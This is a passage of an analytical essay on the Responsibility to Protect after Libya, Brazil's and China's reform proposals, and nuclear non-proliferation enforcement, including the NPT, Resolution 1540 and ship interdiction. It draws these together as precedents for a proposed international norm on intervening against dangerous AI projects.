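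Council members also could not establish afterwards how NATO had used its authority. In November 2011 NATO said it had caused no "confirmed" civilian casualties, but it counted only deaths confirmed by its own investigation, and it did not investigate. Human Rights Watch later found that NATO strikes had killed at least 72 civilians, a third of them children. A UN commission concluded that NATO had avoided large numbers of civilian deaths, but it also found that some targets had no evident military use, and the information NATO supplied did not explain why they were hit. When Russia asked for an inquiry, the American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the request "a distraction and a diversion".

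Seventy-two civilian deaths is a low number for a campaign of that size. But NATO's refusal to account for them is a bad sign for Article XII of the MIRI drafts, which also leaves review until after a strike.

### Did the intervention save lives?

The Council acted on a forecast, which is unusual and makes this case a close parallel to an AI intervention norm. Rice claimed the intervention saved tens of thousands of lives, if not hundreds of thousands. Adams is less specific but also thinks it saved lives. He cites the International Criminal Court's estimate that state forces killed 500 to 700 civilians in February, before the civil war began, and Gaddafi's threat to "cleanse Libya house by house".

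Kuperman doubts that a massacre was coming. Of 949 people wounded in the first seven weeks of fighting in Misrata, 22 were women and eight were children. If the army had fired on civilian areas at random, he argues, about half of the wounded should have been women. Bachman concedes that this test is too strict, because men are more likely to be out on the streets during a battle. The figures still suggest that the army was aiming mainly at fighters, though its conduct in Misrata doesn't prove what it would have done in Benghazi. Nobody can now settle the question, because the intervention removed both the danger, if there was one, and the evidence for it. A strike on an AI project would leave the same doubt, and probably more of it, since Gaddafi at least had a record of killing and had announced his intentions.

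The war's harms are easier to see. Rebels executed prisoners and drove all 30,000 inhabitants out of Tawergha, a town they considered loyal to Gaddafi. They also attacked African migrant workers, whom many Libyans took for mercenaries. Ping had warned in April that weapons from Libyan depots were spreading, and they soon reached armed groups across the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara. The African governments whose peace plan had failed thus had to live with some of the war's effects. Yet in September the new Libyan government's representative thanked the Council for saving thousands of lives by putting the responsibility to protect into practice.

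Governments with weapons programmes also took Libya as a warning against disarming. In 2003 Gaddafi had agreed to stop trying to build nuclear weapons in return for better relations with the West. Days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry described that bargain as a way of disarming a country before invading it. A government under foreign pressure to close an AI project might likewise fear being attacked once it complied.

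### Syria

Protests also began in Syria in March 2011, and President Bashar al-Assad's government responded with mass killing. Russia and China vetoed three draft resolutions, in October 2011, February 2012 and July 2012. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, gave Libya as the reason: "We'll not allow the Libyan experience to be reproduced in Syria."

Garwood-Gowers, who finished his article during the first year of the Syrian war, accepts much of this explanation. He argues that the controversy over NATO's campaign revived old fears of R2P as a pretext for regime change, and that the backlash contributed to the lack of timely action in Syria. Brockmeier et al. also conclude that Libya made the deadlock worse. Adams disagrees and attributes the vetoes to a deeper rift between Russia and China on one side and the three Western permanent members on the other, and to Russia's long-standing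 role as Assad's ally and arms supplier. Adams worked for an organisation that promotes R2P, so he had an interest in clearing it of blame, but the voting record mostly supports him.

Russia and China had jointly vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, well before Libya. None of the three Syrian drafts would have authorised force, and the February one said so. If the two governments had feared only another bombing campaign, that statement should have largely reassured them. It did not, partly because the draft also backed an Arab League plan for Assad to hand power to his deputy. Russia would probably have protected Assad in any case.

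In October 2011 Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained, and South Africa's ambassador complained that states had abused recent resolutions by going far beyond their mandates. In February 2012, when the draft ruled out force, thirteen members voted for it, including India, South Africa, Pakistan, Morocco, Togo and every other developing country on the Council except China. Libya therefore seems to explain why several developing countries hesitated, but it explains the vetoes much less well. It did give Russia and China an argument that other governments found respectable, which made using the veto less politically damaging.

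### What the Council went on authorising

Brockmeier et al. note that after the Libya intervention, the Security Council mandated the use of force to protect civilians more often than in any comparable period, with mandates in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and South Sudan. Adams counts eleven resolutions that referred to R2P in the three years after resolution 1973, compared with four in the five years before it.

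These figures show that the Council had not abandoned the protection of civilians. They are weak evidence of its willingness to coerce an unwilling government, which is the part of R2P that Libya tested. In all four countries the recognised authorities had agreed to the foreign troops, who were there mainly to deal with armed groups or protect civilians from fighting. The missions resembled the African Union's invited peace operations more than they did the bombing of Libya.

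The terms of these mandates were tighter as well. In December 2012 the Council authorised an African-led force for Mali for an initial period of one year. In March 2013 it created a brigade to attack rebels in eastern Congo, with troops from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, again for a year and "without creating a precedent". Libya may not have been the cause, since UN peacekeeping mandates usually expire unless the Council renews them. But an expiry date means that interveners need nine votes and no veto to continue, whereas under resolution 1973, which had no expiry date, critics would have needed them to stop the operation.

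### The norm and its use

The open-ended mandate left developing countries without influence once they had voted. Five of them supplied half the votes for resolution 1973, but the states with the aircraft then decided which measures were necessary and when the danger had passed. Their duty to report to the Council gave it no control over the operation. Brazil responded in November 2011 by proposing criteria and monitoring for such operations. *Responsibility While Protecting* (Tourinho et al., 2015) examines this attempt to reform R2P. Article XII has the same weakness as the Libya mandate, because it lets the acting state decide when the threat has abated.

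Most critics did not reject R2P itself. The African Union's committee supported both resolutions while protesting its exclusion, and South Africa argued that NATO was carrying out resolution 1973 in a way that went against its purpose. In Zimmermann and colleagues' terms, this was mainly a dispute about application, which a norm can survive. Rugunda's demand for African consent came closer to challenging the core of the norm, because it would have taken the final decision away from the Security Council.

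The Libya intervention left South Africa wary of even the early steps towards coercion, though still willing to condemn a government for killing its people. It had voted for force in Libya in March 2011, but it abstained on Syria that October. In February 2012 it supported a draft resolution on Syria that excluded force, but it abstained in July, when the Western powers proposed to threaten Assad with sanctions under Chapter VII.

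## Brazil's "responsibility while protecting" and the norm since

Brazil abstained on the resolution that authorised force in Libya and was a member of the Security Council during the air campaign that followed. In September 2011 its president, Dilma Rousseff, complained to the General Assembly that people talked a lot about the responsibility to protect and very little about "responsibility while protecting" (RwP). On 9 November the Brazilian ambassador to the UN, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, presented the Council with a short note that set out RwP as a list of conditions. Brazil (2011) addressed the note to the UN Secretary-General. Brazil's term on the Council was about to end, and it probably wanted the Assembly to carry on the debate.

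The note was also a concession, because Brazil had long treated sovereignty as a bar to intervention and now accepted that outsiders may sometimes use force to stop atrocities. Kenkel (2016), in *Brazil and the Responsibility While Protecting Initiative*, links the change to Brazil's hope of a permanent seat on a reformed Council. The established powers expect a permanent member to be willing to use force to protect people in other countries, but Brazil has a deep aversion to force. Strict conditions on intervention offered Brazil a way to back R2P without giving up that tradition.

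### The conditions

Serbin and Serbin Pont, in *Brazil´s Responsibility while Protecting*, reprint the note's nine guidelines and quote its most demanding sentence, which says the three pillars of R2P "must follow a strict line of political subordination and chronological sequencing". Outsiders would first have to leave protection to the state, then help it, and only then consider coercion. The 2005 summit had not required this order, and Kenkel regards it as the note's one real innovation.

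Brazil also wanted governments to exhaust all peaceful means before using force, and to analyse the likely consequences of military action in each case. Force as a last resort was an old idea, but "exhaust" was stricter than the summit's wording, which required only that peaceful means be "inadequate". The Council may judge peaceful means inadequate before trying them, and Brazil's wording would have ruled that out.

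Under Brazil's proposal, force would need authorisation from the Security Council under Chapter VII or, "in exceptional circumstances", from the General Assembly under its Uniting for Peace resolution. The 2005 summit had mentioned only the Council, so this clause reopened a route around the veto that governments had closed. Its legal basis was weak, because the Assembly can only recommend action. But it would have shifted some influence towards developing countries, which hold a majority in the Assembly. The clause also doesn't fit the suspicion in some Western capitals that Brazil merely wanted to obstruct interventions.

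Under Brazil's guidelines, any mandate would have legal, operational and time limits, and the intervening states would have to keep to its letter and spirit. The time limit mattered most after the open-ended mandate for Libya. But the guidelines were to apply until the Council suspended the authorisation "by a new resolution", so if a mandate had no deadline, critics of a campaign would have been no more able to end it than they were in 2011.

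The use of force also had to "produce as little violence and instability as possible" and never cause more harm than the Council had authorised it to prevent. Few governments would disagree with this in principle, but it is very hard to apply during a campaign because the harm prevented can only be predicted, as it was in Benghazi. According to Kenkel, Brazilian diplomats argued that one death from an intervention was too many, a standard that would rule out almost any bombing.

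In the last two guidelines, Brazil called for better procedures for the Council to monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions, and for the Council to hold those states accountable. This addressed the main grievance over Libya, but Brazil did not work out who would do the monitoring, what information commanders would have to provide, or what would happen to a state that exceeded its mandate. The last gap was serious because the likely offenders included permanent members with a veto.

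### Objections and replies

On 21 February 2012, Brazil's foreign minister, Antonio Patriota, discussed the note with other governments in New York. Stuenkel (2013), in *Brazil's enigmatic retreat*, recalls a packed room and a list of speakers so long that the meeting lasted all day. Guatemala's ambassador thanked Brazil for taking the initiative (Rosenthal 2012, *Remarks of Gert Rosenthal*). Other speakers welcomed the discussion but attacked the note's central demand.

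Critics objected mainly that a strict sequence would delay rescue. Luck (2012), in *Opening Statement of Dr. Edward C. Luck*, told the meeting that "delaying a response does not make it more responsible", and that there might be no good options left once deaths began to mount. Wittig (2012), in *Remarks of Ambassador Dr. Peter Wittig*, argued for Germany that the sequence, together with the duty to exhaust all peaceful means, would limit "timely, decisive and tailor-made solutions". The United States wanted the Council to weigh the risks and harms of acting instead of counting the steps it had already taken. Western diplomats also pointed out that mediation often works because it is backed by the threat of force, and that the sequence would remove this threat during mediation.

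This objection is strong. In September 2012 the political scientist Alex Bellamy asked what chronology would have meant in Rwanda, where it would have been absurd to help the government protect its people while it organised their killing. The sequence makes more sense where a government is weak or mediation has barely begun. Brazil and the African Union thought mediation had barely begun in Libya.

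Luck also warned against setting stricter rules for R2P than for other uses of force. But most of Brazil's guidelines covered the use of force in general, "including in the exercise of the responsibility to protect", so his objection was only partly fair. France and Britain had never wanted R2P to restrict their freedom to intervene, and they are unlikely to have preferred limits on all their uses of force.

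Kenkel lists a more technical complaint, that Brazil mixed the rules on going to war with the rules on conduct in war. Lawyers keep these apart because soldiers on both sides must spare civilians whichever side is in the right, and one unlawful air strike does not make a lawful war unlawful. Authorisation and last resort belong to the first set of rules, while respect for international humanitarian law belongs to the second. Brazil put them all in one list, so a commander's mistake might seem to cancel the Council's authorisation. However, neither set deals well with a mandate whose purpose changes along the way, so neither fully covered the charge of regime change in Libya.

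Some critics said the note added nothing to existing law, which fits most of the guidelines, since they repeated the Charter or the 2001 commission, as Wittig observed. Others called the note a Trojan horse for tying the West's hands. This criticism fits the sequence, which was new and would have restricted the Council.

The most useful support came from Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired that commission. Evans (2012), in *Statement by the Hon Gareth Evans*, supported two elements of the proposal but did not take up the sequence. He wanted the Council to consider, before authorising force, essentially the same five criteria that Annan's panel had proposed in 2004 and the summit had dropped. He also wanted a mechanism to keep all fifteen members informed about how states were using a mandate, provided it respected military needs and did not micromanage commanders.

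After Libya the Council could not agree even on condemning the violence in Syria, let alone on sanctions. Evans thought it would remain unable to agree on mild measures until its members agreed on how to handle extreme ones, because some of them now saw every condemnation as a step towards bombing. His explanation fits the hesitation of India and South Africa much better than Russia's vetoes.

In his July 2012 annual report on R2P, the United Nations' *Responsibility to protect* (2012), Ban Ki-moon welcomed Brazil's "responsibility while protecting" but largely changed its meaning. Brazil had coined the phrase to restrain intervening states, whereas Ban wrote that acting responsibly required early warning and early engagement, and that it was irresponsible to wait while atrocities escalated. He rejected any fixed order among the pillars and any rule that would allow coercion only after everything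 else had failed. He called suggestions for reviewing how states use their mandates "useful catalysts for further discussion" but did not endorse a review mechanism.

### Brazil softens, and others do not

Governments debated Ban's report at an informal dialogue of the General Assembly on 5 September. By then Brazil had given up the strict sequence. Its representative wanted sequencing to be "logical, based on political prudence", without "arbitrary check-lists", according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Timely and Decisive Response* (2012). She still asked for criteria before any mandate and for a review process for Council members to discuss a mandate while states were carrying it out.

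Other developing countries continued to defend the sequencing that Brazil had dropped. Pakistan and Malaysia insisted on a strict chronological order. India, which had invoked "responsibility while protecting" in the Security Council that June, called Ban's claim that the pillars had no sequence "wrong and misleading" and wanted enough time for milder measures to work. The United Nations' *World Not Fulfilling ‘Never Again’ Vow* (2012) records that Malaysia's representative also doubted that anyone could hold a state responsible for crimes it had not yet committed "unless we are able to tell the future". That doubt would apply more strongly to an AI intervention norm, because the disaster it concerns has never happened anywhere.

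Twenty-four states, 15 of them developing countries, and the European Union discussed RwP that day. Most were friendly to the idea but did not campaign for it. Serbin and Serbin Pont describe reactions in the Global South as fairly muted. China and Russia were polite but sceptical, partly because Brazil had accepted that intervention was sometimes necessary. Latin American governments from Guatemala to Venezuela offered support, apparently more out of regional solidarity than conviction, since Brazil had not consulted them before it published the note. It hadn't consulted Brazilian civil society either.

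### Why the proposal faded

Brazil never published a revised note, so critics kept attacking the original note's strict sequence long after Brazil had abandoned it. Rousseff mentioned RwP briefly in her 2012 General Assembly speech and not at all in 2013. In November 2012 Brazilian researchers and officials met foreign experts in Brasília to discuss R2P, and the Igarapé Institute's conference report (2013) concluded that Brazil had launched RwP with no clear strategy for promoting it.

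Brazilian diplomats told Stuenkel that they had achieved their aim of starting a debate, and that a country no longer on the Security Council could not lead it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the note, which made specific demands that nobody had met. The second is weak too, because Canada was not on the Council when it promoted R2P between 2001 and 2005.

Another explanation is that RwP was largely Patriota's personal project, and that Rousseff had little interest in foreign policy. After Patriota left the ministry in August 2013, his successor cared less about security questions. But Stuenkel was already writing about Brazil's retreat before then, and dated the proposal's peak to the February 2012 meeting. Patriota's departure therefore better explains why nobody revived the proposal than why it stalled.

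Brazil probably backed away from the proposal mainly because of how it was received. Brazil was not used to proposing rules on the use of force, and Serbin and Serbin Pont think that its diplomats were unprepared for the criticism. They had expected to bring Western governments and the sceptics closer together, but neither side showed much enthusiasm. Brazil also needed Western goodwill to get a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Kenkel adds that some Western supporters of R2P saw the proposal's value only after Brazil had backed away. Budget cuts and the political crisis of 2016 then limited what Brazil could do abroad.

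In 2014 Brazil was still asking the General Assembly to give RwP "full regard" in its ten-year evaluation of R2P. The Security Council has adopted neither the criteria nor the monitoring mechanism. Kenkel argues that RwP continued to shape debates about intervention, and governments did keep using its vocabulary, but no intervening state has had to act differently because of it.

Some of the criticism of Brazil's note may have been about who proposed it. The policy analyst Thorsten Benner, whom Serbin and Serbin Pont quote, argues that Western elites see making norms as their own business and expect other countries only to adopt or reject the result. The note's strict sequence was a bad idea and would have drawn some criticism whoever proposed it. But Evans showed in February 2012 that a sympathetic reader could separate the sequence from the rest of the note, and the Western governments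 on the Council made little effort to do so.

### China's "responsible protection"

Four months after Brazil's note, a Chinese scholar published a stricter alternative. Ruan Zongze was vice-president of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. In China Daily's *UN-authorized humanitarian intervention should seek to protect innocent civilians* (2012), he accused the West of using R2P in Libya to pursue "hegemony in the name of humanity" and proposed "responsible protection" in its place. It had six elements:

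- Intervention must protect civilians and regional stability, and must not favour a political faction or armed force.
- Only the Security Council may authorise it.
- Diplomatic and political means must be exhausted first.
- The aim must be to prevent or relieve a humanitarian disaster, and not to overthrow a government.
- The country must receive sustained help with rebuilding afterwards.
- The UN must monitor and evaluate the operation and hold the interveners accountable.

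Like Brazil, Ruan wanted force to be a last resort and its use to be monitored, though neither gave much detail about how monitoring would work. He left out the General Assembly, which Brazil had included and where China has no veto. His demand for help with rebuilding revived a duty from the 2001 report that the 2005 summit had omitted. Garwood-Gowers calls the proposal "semi-official" because China has never formally adopted it, and judges that it would permit force in fewer cases than either Brazil's note or the 2001 report.

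In October 2013 the institute invited scholars and practitioners from the BRICS countries to Beijing to discuss the idea. Evans attended and reported in Gulf News' *Protecting civilians responsibly* that there was wide agreement that R2P was here to stay and strong support for tough criteria and better supervision. He warned the Western powers that if they dismissed these concerns as spoiling tactics, they would find it almost impossible to get another mandate for force against mass atrocities. Evans is an optimist about R2P, and the meeting bound no government. Even so, the two proposals show that Brazil and influential people in China both wanted any state that intervenes to have a narrow purpose and accept continuing supervision.

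### Votes and debates since 2018

After its 2009 formal debate on R2P, the General Assembly discussed the norm only in informal dialogues until 2017. Formal debates resumed in 2018 and have taken place every year since, except 2020. The change led to recorded votes, which are a better test of support than speeches because governments that like R2P are more likely to speak.

In September 2018 the Assembly voted 93 to 16, with 17 abstentions, to put R2P on its agenda for the coming session. In May 2021 it voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to make the debate an annual item and ask the Secretary-General for a report each year. China and Russia voted against, along with Bolivia, Cuba, Egypt, Indonesia, Venezuela, Zimbabwe and others. Burundi also voted against, though it had spoken strongly in favour of R2P in 2012, before the African Union threatened to send troops there.

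These votes measured only whether governments wanted to debate R2P every year, and a vote in favour committed nobody to accept force. Indonesia explained that it supported R2P but saw no need for a separate permanent agenda item, which is plausible given that it had endorsed all three pillars in 2009. Still, the Global Centre had counted only two outright opponents in 2012, and 43 governments declined to support even an annual debate in 2021.

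At R2P's twentieth-anniversary debate in June and July 2025, 58 states and the European Union spoke on behalf of 99 countries. Costa Rica counted more than 215 resolutions of UN bodies that refer to R2P. Ghana said that R2P faced "a crisis of confidence, not of its ideals, but of its implementation", according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2025 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2025). Venezuela, speaking for a group of self-described friends of the UN Charter, called Palestinian suffering a "grim testament" to double standards. Timor-Leste, which gained independence with the help of an international force, blamed the UN's paralysis on geopolitical rivalries and the misuse of vetoes.

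The debate on 6 July 2026 was somewhat smaller. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) counts 50 states and two organisations, the European Union and an East African bloc, which together spoke for 89 countries. Twenty speakers, on behalf of 68 states, raised Gaza and the occupied Palestinian territory, many of them as an example of selective protection. Suriname, speaking in these debates for the first time, wanted responses to depend on the gravity of a situation, not on geopolitics. Eleven speakers raised the risk that new technologies, including AI, would help people incite or commit atrocities.

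Developing countries' complaints have partly changed since Libya. In 2011 they mostly complained that powerful states had done too much. In 2025 and 2026 many complained that those states had done too little in Gaza, Sudan or Myanmar, and that the veto protected the friends of permanent members. By July 2026, 118 states supported a French and Mexican initiative for permanent members to voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Governments that make this complaint do not necessarily want more armed intervention, since the Council could also demand a ceasefire, impose sanctions or refer a case to the International Criminal Court.

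### Prevention and force

Nearly every government that speaks in these debates supports prevention. This includes early warning, mediation, courts, help for weak institutions, and officials assigned to watch for signs of atrocities. In 2012 the participants agreed unanimously that prevention was important but argued about the third pillar. In 2026 the Global Centre counted 24 speakers, representing 63 states, who wanted to build prevention into every level of government, and 34 speakers, representing 79 states, who called for justice for victims. It gave no count of states that supported military force.

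Several developing countries have expressed reservations about coercion. Brazil told the Assembly in 2014 that non-coercive means protect civilians best. It also objected to classing force used with a government's consent as "prevention", since that would leave only force used without consent under "response". At the 2026 debate, Indonesia's delegate said that prevention comes through dialogue and development, "not coercion or unilateral sanctions", and Nigeria's delegate called for partnership over unilateral action. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home* (2026).

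One delegate did ask for a Council resolution under Chapter VII. He represented Myanmar but opposed the generals who had seized power there in 2021. Libya's delegate had begged the Council to act against his own ruler in 2011. Governments in secure control of their territory almost never ask for coercion, though opponents of a country's rulers sometimes want it badly.

Cuba objected that there were no clear criteria for who decides when R2P applies, and cited the American blockade as a case of humanitarian language used as a pretext for regime change. Cuba has opposed R2P from the start, but Switzerland, a supporter, asked much the same question in 2009. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, still formally decides on coercive measures.

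## Enforcing nuclear non-proliferation: the bargain and the objections

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is probably the nearest model for a worldwide limit on advanced AI, because it permits a civilian technology but bars most countries from one catastrophic use of it. Nearly all the governments that failed to agree on non-proliferation at the 2005 summit already belonged to the NPT. Powerful states have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons with new laws, ship searches, sanctions and bombing. Developing countries have accepted some of these measures and opposed the rest.

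### The bargain

Under the NPT, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that did are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which also hold the vetoes on the Security Council. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to show that their nuclear work is peaceful.

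They got two promises in exchange. Article IV, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Under Article VI, every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for either, and vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* points out that the inspections apply only to the countries without weapons. Inspectors therefore don't check whether the five are disarming, while a country that secretly works on a bomb can expect inspections and perhaps sanctions.

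Developing countries have complained for decades that the five broke their side of the bargain, and the record mostly supports them. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. At the treaty's 2000 review conference, the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which InDepthNews (2026) describes as a solemn legal commitment. The five can reply that the number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, China is enlarging its own, and the five have never opened talks on eliminating all their warheads. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) repeats the movement's old demand that efforts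 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons proceed in parallel with disarmament.

Members review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a final document. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said one important reason was a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on the paragraph, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected facilities.

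Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the conference's failure to agree on a final document to a deadlock over a single regional issue. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Goodman is probably right about what blocked the document, but by then it offered little to countries without nuclear weapons. IPS News (2026) reported that the final draft had weakened much of the earlier wording on the nuclear states' obligations.

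### Why almost everyone joined anyway

UN Press' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 parties to the treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India took part in the negotiations in the 1960s but refused to sign, because the treaty let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, when a senior adviser to its prime minister called the system "nuclear apartheid". Because India first tested after the treaty's cut-off date for recognised nuclear-weapon states, it could now join only by giving up its arsenal.

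Other critics of the inequality also held out for a long time. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. South Africa joined in 1991, after secretly building six bombs and taking them apart. But most developing countries had no prospect of making a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. In return, they got some assurance that their neighbours would not make one either, and a claim on foreign help with reactors, medicine and agriculture. Many went further and banned nuclear weapons from their own regions, beginning with Latin America in 1967.

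In 1995 the members had to decide how long the NPT would last. Many developing countries wanted to renew it for fixed periods, which would have let them threaten to end it if the five nuclear-weapon states did not disarm. South Africa instead helped arrange a package that made the treaty permanent, with new pledges on disarmament and on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. That zone still does not exist, and the 2015 review conference collapsed in a dispute over a meeting to discuss it. The developing countries had given up most of their leverage by making the treaty permanent.

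India did rather well by staying outside the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, exempted it from the rule against selling nuclear technology to countries that refuse full inspections. The United States pushed the exemption through because it wanted India as a partner. India kept its bombs and gained much of the trade that Article IV had promised to countries that gave them up. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from a defence institute in New Delhi, accepts that the treaty is formally universal but argues that its authority is increasingly in doubt. India has an interest in that conclusion, though many of the treaty's members would agree with it.

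### Resolution 1540: the Council makes law

The NPT binds governments and contains little about smugglers and terrorists. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to close this gap. A few months later A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme, confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) orders every state to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials at home and control their export. The Council acted under Chapter VII, so these orders bind even governments that have signed none of the weapons treaties. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) observed that such resolutions create law much faster than treaty negotiations. The Council had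 legislated this way before, in 2001, when it ordered all states to suppress the financing of terrorism.

The five permanent members negotiated the draft among themselves for months before showing it to anyone else. Six governments, including Mexico and South Africa, then asked for a public debate, and about fifty countries signed up to speak on 22 April 2004. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) records broad agreement that terrorists must not get such weapons, but considerable unease about the method.

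Several speakers denied that the Council could legislate at all. Indonesia's delegate said that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily, and Iran's said the Charter did not allow the Council to act as a "global legislature". India's ambassador asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Mexico worried about setting a precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", a category that now includes AI. Some richer countries shared the concern. Switzerland accepted Council lawmaking only in exceptional circumstances, and Japan asked the Council to be cautious.

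Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, thought that a council in which five nuclear powers held vetoes was the wrong body to oversee non-proliferation. He also argued that the threat from non-state actors "may be real, but it is not imminent", and so did not amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter. A government hosting a suspect AI project could make the same argument.

Singapore's ambassador, Kishore Mahbubani, gave the best answer to this. For a small state, he said, one such attack "can mean the physical end of the country". He agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said it could take years to negotiate. Algeria and Angola also accepted that the Council had to act. The Philippines was willing to support the draft as an exceptional measure, though its ambassador, Lauro Baja, said that "those who are bound should be heard".

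Many delegations suspected that a resolution under Chapter VII would prepare the way for military action. Cuba feared that some powers might read it as advance permission to attack countries they suspected of having weapons. Akram pointed to the phrase "combat by all means" in the draft. The French ambassador acknowledged widespread misgivings on this point, and Britain's delegate promised that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

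Other objections were practical. South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, who would later argue for R2P, warned that vague controls on materials with civilian uses could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Egypt's ambassador told the UN Security Council that many states would need technical help to comply, and that it was dangerous to apply Chapter VII to problems beyond a government's control. Controls on AI chips could also affect hospitals and universities, which use the same chips, and many governments would need technical help because they have few people who understand them.

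Almost every developing country that spoke wanted more about disarmament. Peru's ambassador reminded the Council of the "quid pro quo" between non-proliferation and disarmament. The sponsors conceded some points but not others.

| Objection | Some of those who raised it | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The Council should not legislate | India, Indonesia, Iran, Egypt, Mexico | The orders stayed, but each state writes its own laws |
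| Chapter VII might lead to force | Pakistan, Cuba, Indonesia, Non-Aligned Movement | Chapter VII stayed; the text does not authorise force |
| The draft neglected disarmament | Brazil, Algeria, Peru, South Africa | References in the preamble only |
| States might have to obey treaties they had not joined | India, Pakistan | Treaty duties apply only to the parties |
| The monitoring committee had no clear limits | Algeria, Pakistan, Egypt | A maximum of two years |
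| The draft mentioned the interdiction of shipments | China | The sponsors deleted the word |

The resolution passed on 28 April by fifteen votes to none. The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) shows that some states conceded little by voting in favour. Although the Council had just legislated for the world, Pakistan's representative, Akram, declared after voting for the resolution that "the Security Council cannot legislate for the world" and that Pakistan would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites. Brazil still saw no need to put the whole text under Chapter VII. Baja, whose country had become a sponsor, said the danger should override "any legal niceties". The day before the vote, Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, gave general support but refused to accept outside standards that went against India's interests or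 infringed its sovereignty.

Developing countries could accept resolution 1540 because each government enforces it on its own territory, against people whom hardly any government would defend. The committee overseeing the resolution was initially limited to two years, but Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the Council renewed it in 2006, and its current mandate runs until 2032. Governments that accept an emergency measure because it is temporary therefore have reason to consider that it may be extended.

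A similar resolution could order every state to regulate its AI developers, but copying the wording of Resolution 1540 would leave a large gap. That resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so a company with a government licence to train a dangerous system could fall outside the definition.

### Searching ships

In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the cargo go because no law forbade the sale. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków the following May. Its members promise to stop suspicious cargoes in their own ports and waters, to search ships that fly their own flags, and to consider letting other members search those ships. The initiative has no treaty and no headquarters. More than a hundred governments have endorsed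 it, including Singapore, the Philippines and Malaysia, but China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa have not.

Cuba set out a legal case against the initiative in the debate on resolution 1540. On the high seas, only the country whose flag a ship flies may normally stop it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows warships to board foreign vessels suspected of piracy, slave trading and a few other activities, but carrying weapons is not one of them. Foreign ships also have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters. Cuba's delegate argued that the participants had given themselves powers under rules that most states had no part in drafting, and that the strongest navies could abuse these powers by intercepting any cargo on "arbitrary criteria".

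The argument is right about the law of the sea, but it objects to powers that the initiative does not formally claim. Participants say they act within existing law, which in practice means using their own jurisdiction or getting consent. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert it to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya's secret nuclear programme. Consent can amount to no more than a failure to reply, though. Liberia, whose flag thousands of foreign-owned ships fly, signed an agreement that lets the United States board a suspect vessel if Liberian officials have not answered within two hours.

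Cuba also predicted that some states would treat resolution 1540 as approval of the initiative. The final text only "calls upon" states to take "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with international law, so it authorises no searches without consent. Minutes after the vote, however, the American ambassador cited that passage, urged all countries to "intercept" illicit shipments, and invited them to join the initiative. A similar dispute might arise if navies searched ships for smuggled AI chips. Governments that had agreed to cooperate on customs checks might find others describing this as consent to the searches.

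### Sanctions

Developing countries have sometimes supported sanctions over nuclear programmes when the decision went through an international body. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. India, Brazil and Egypt voted in favour, and only Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December without a dissenting vote.

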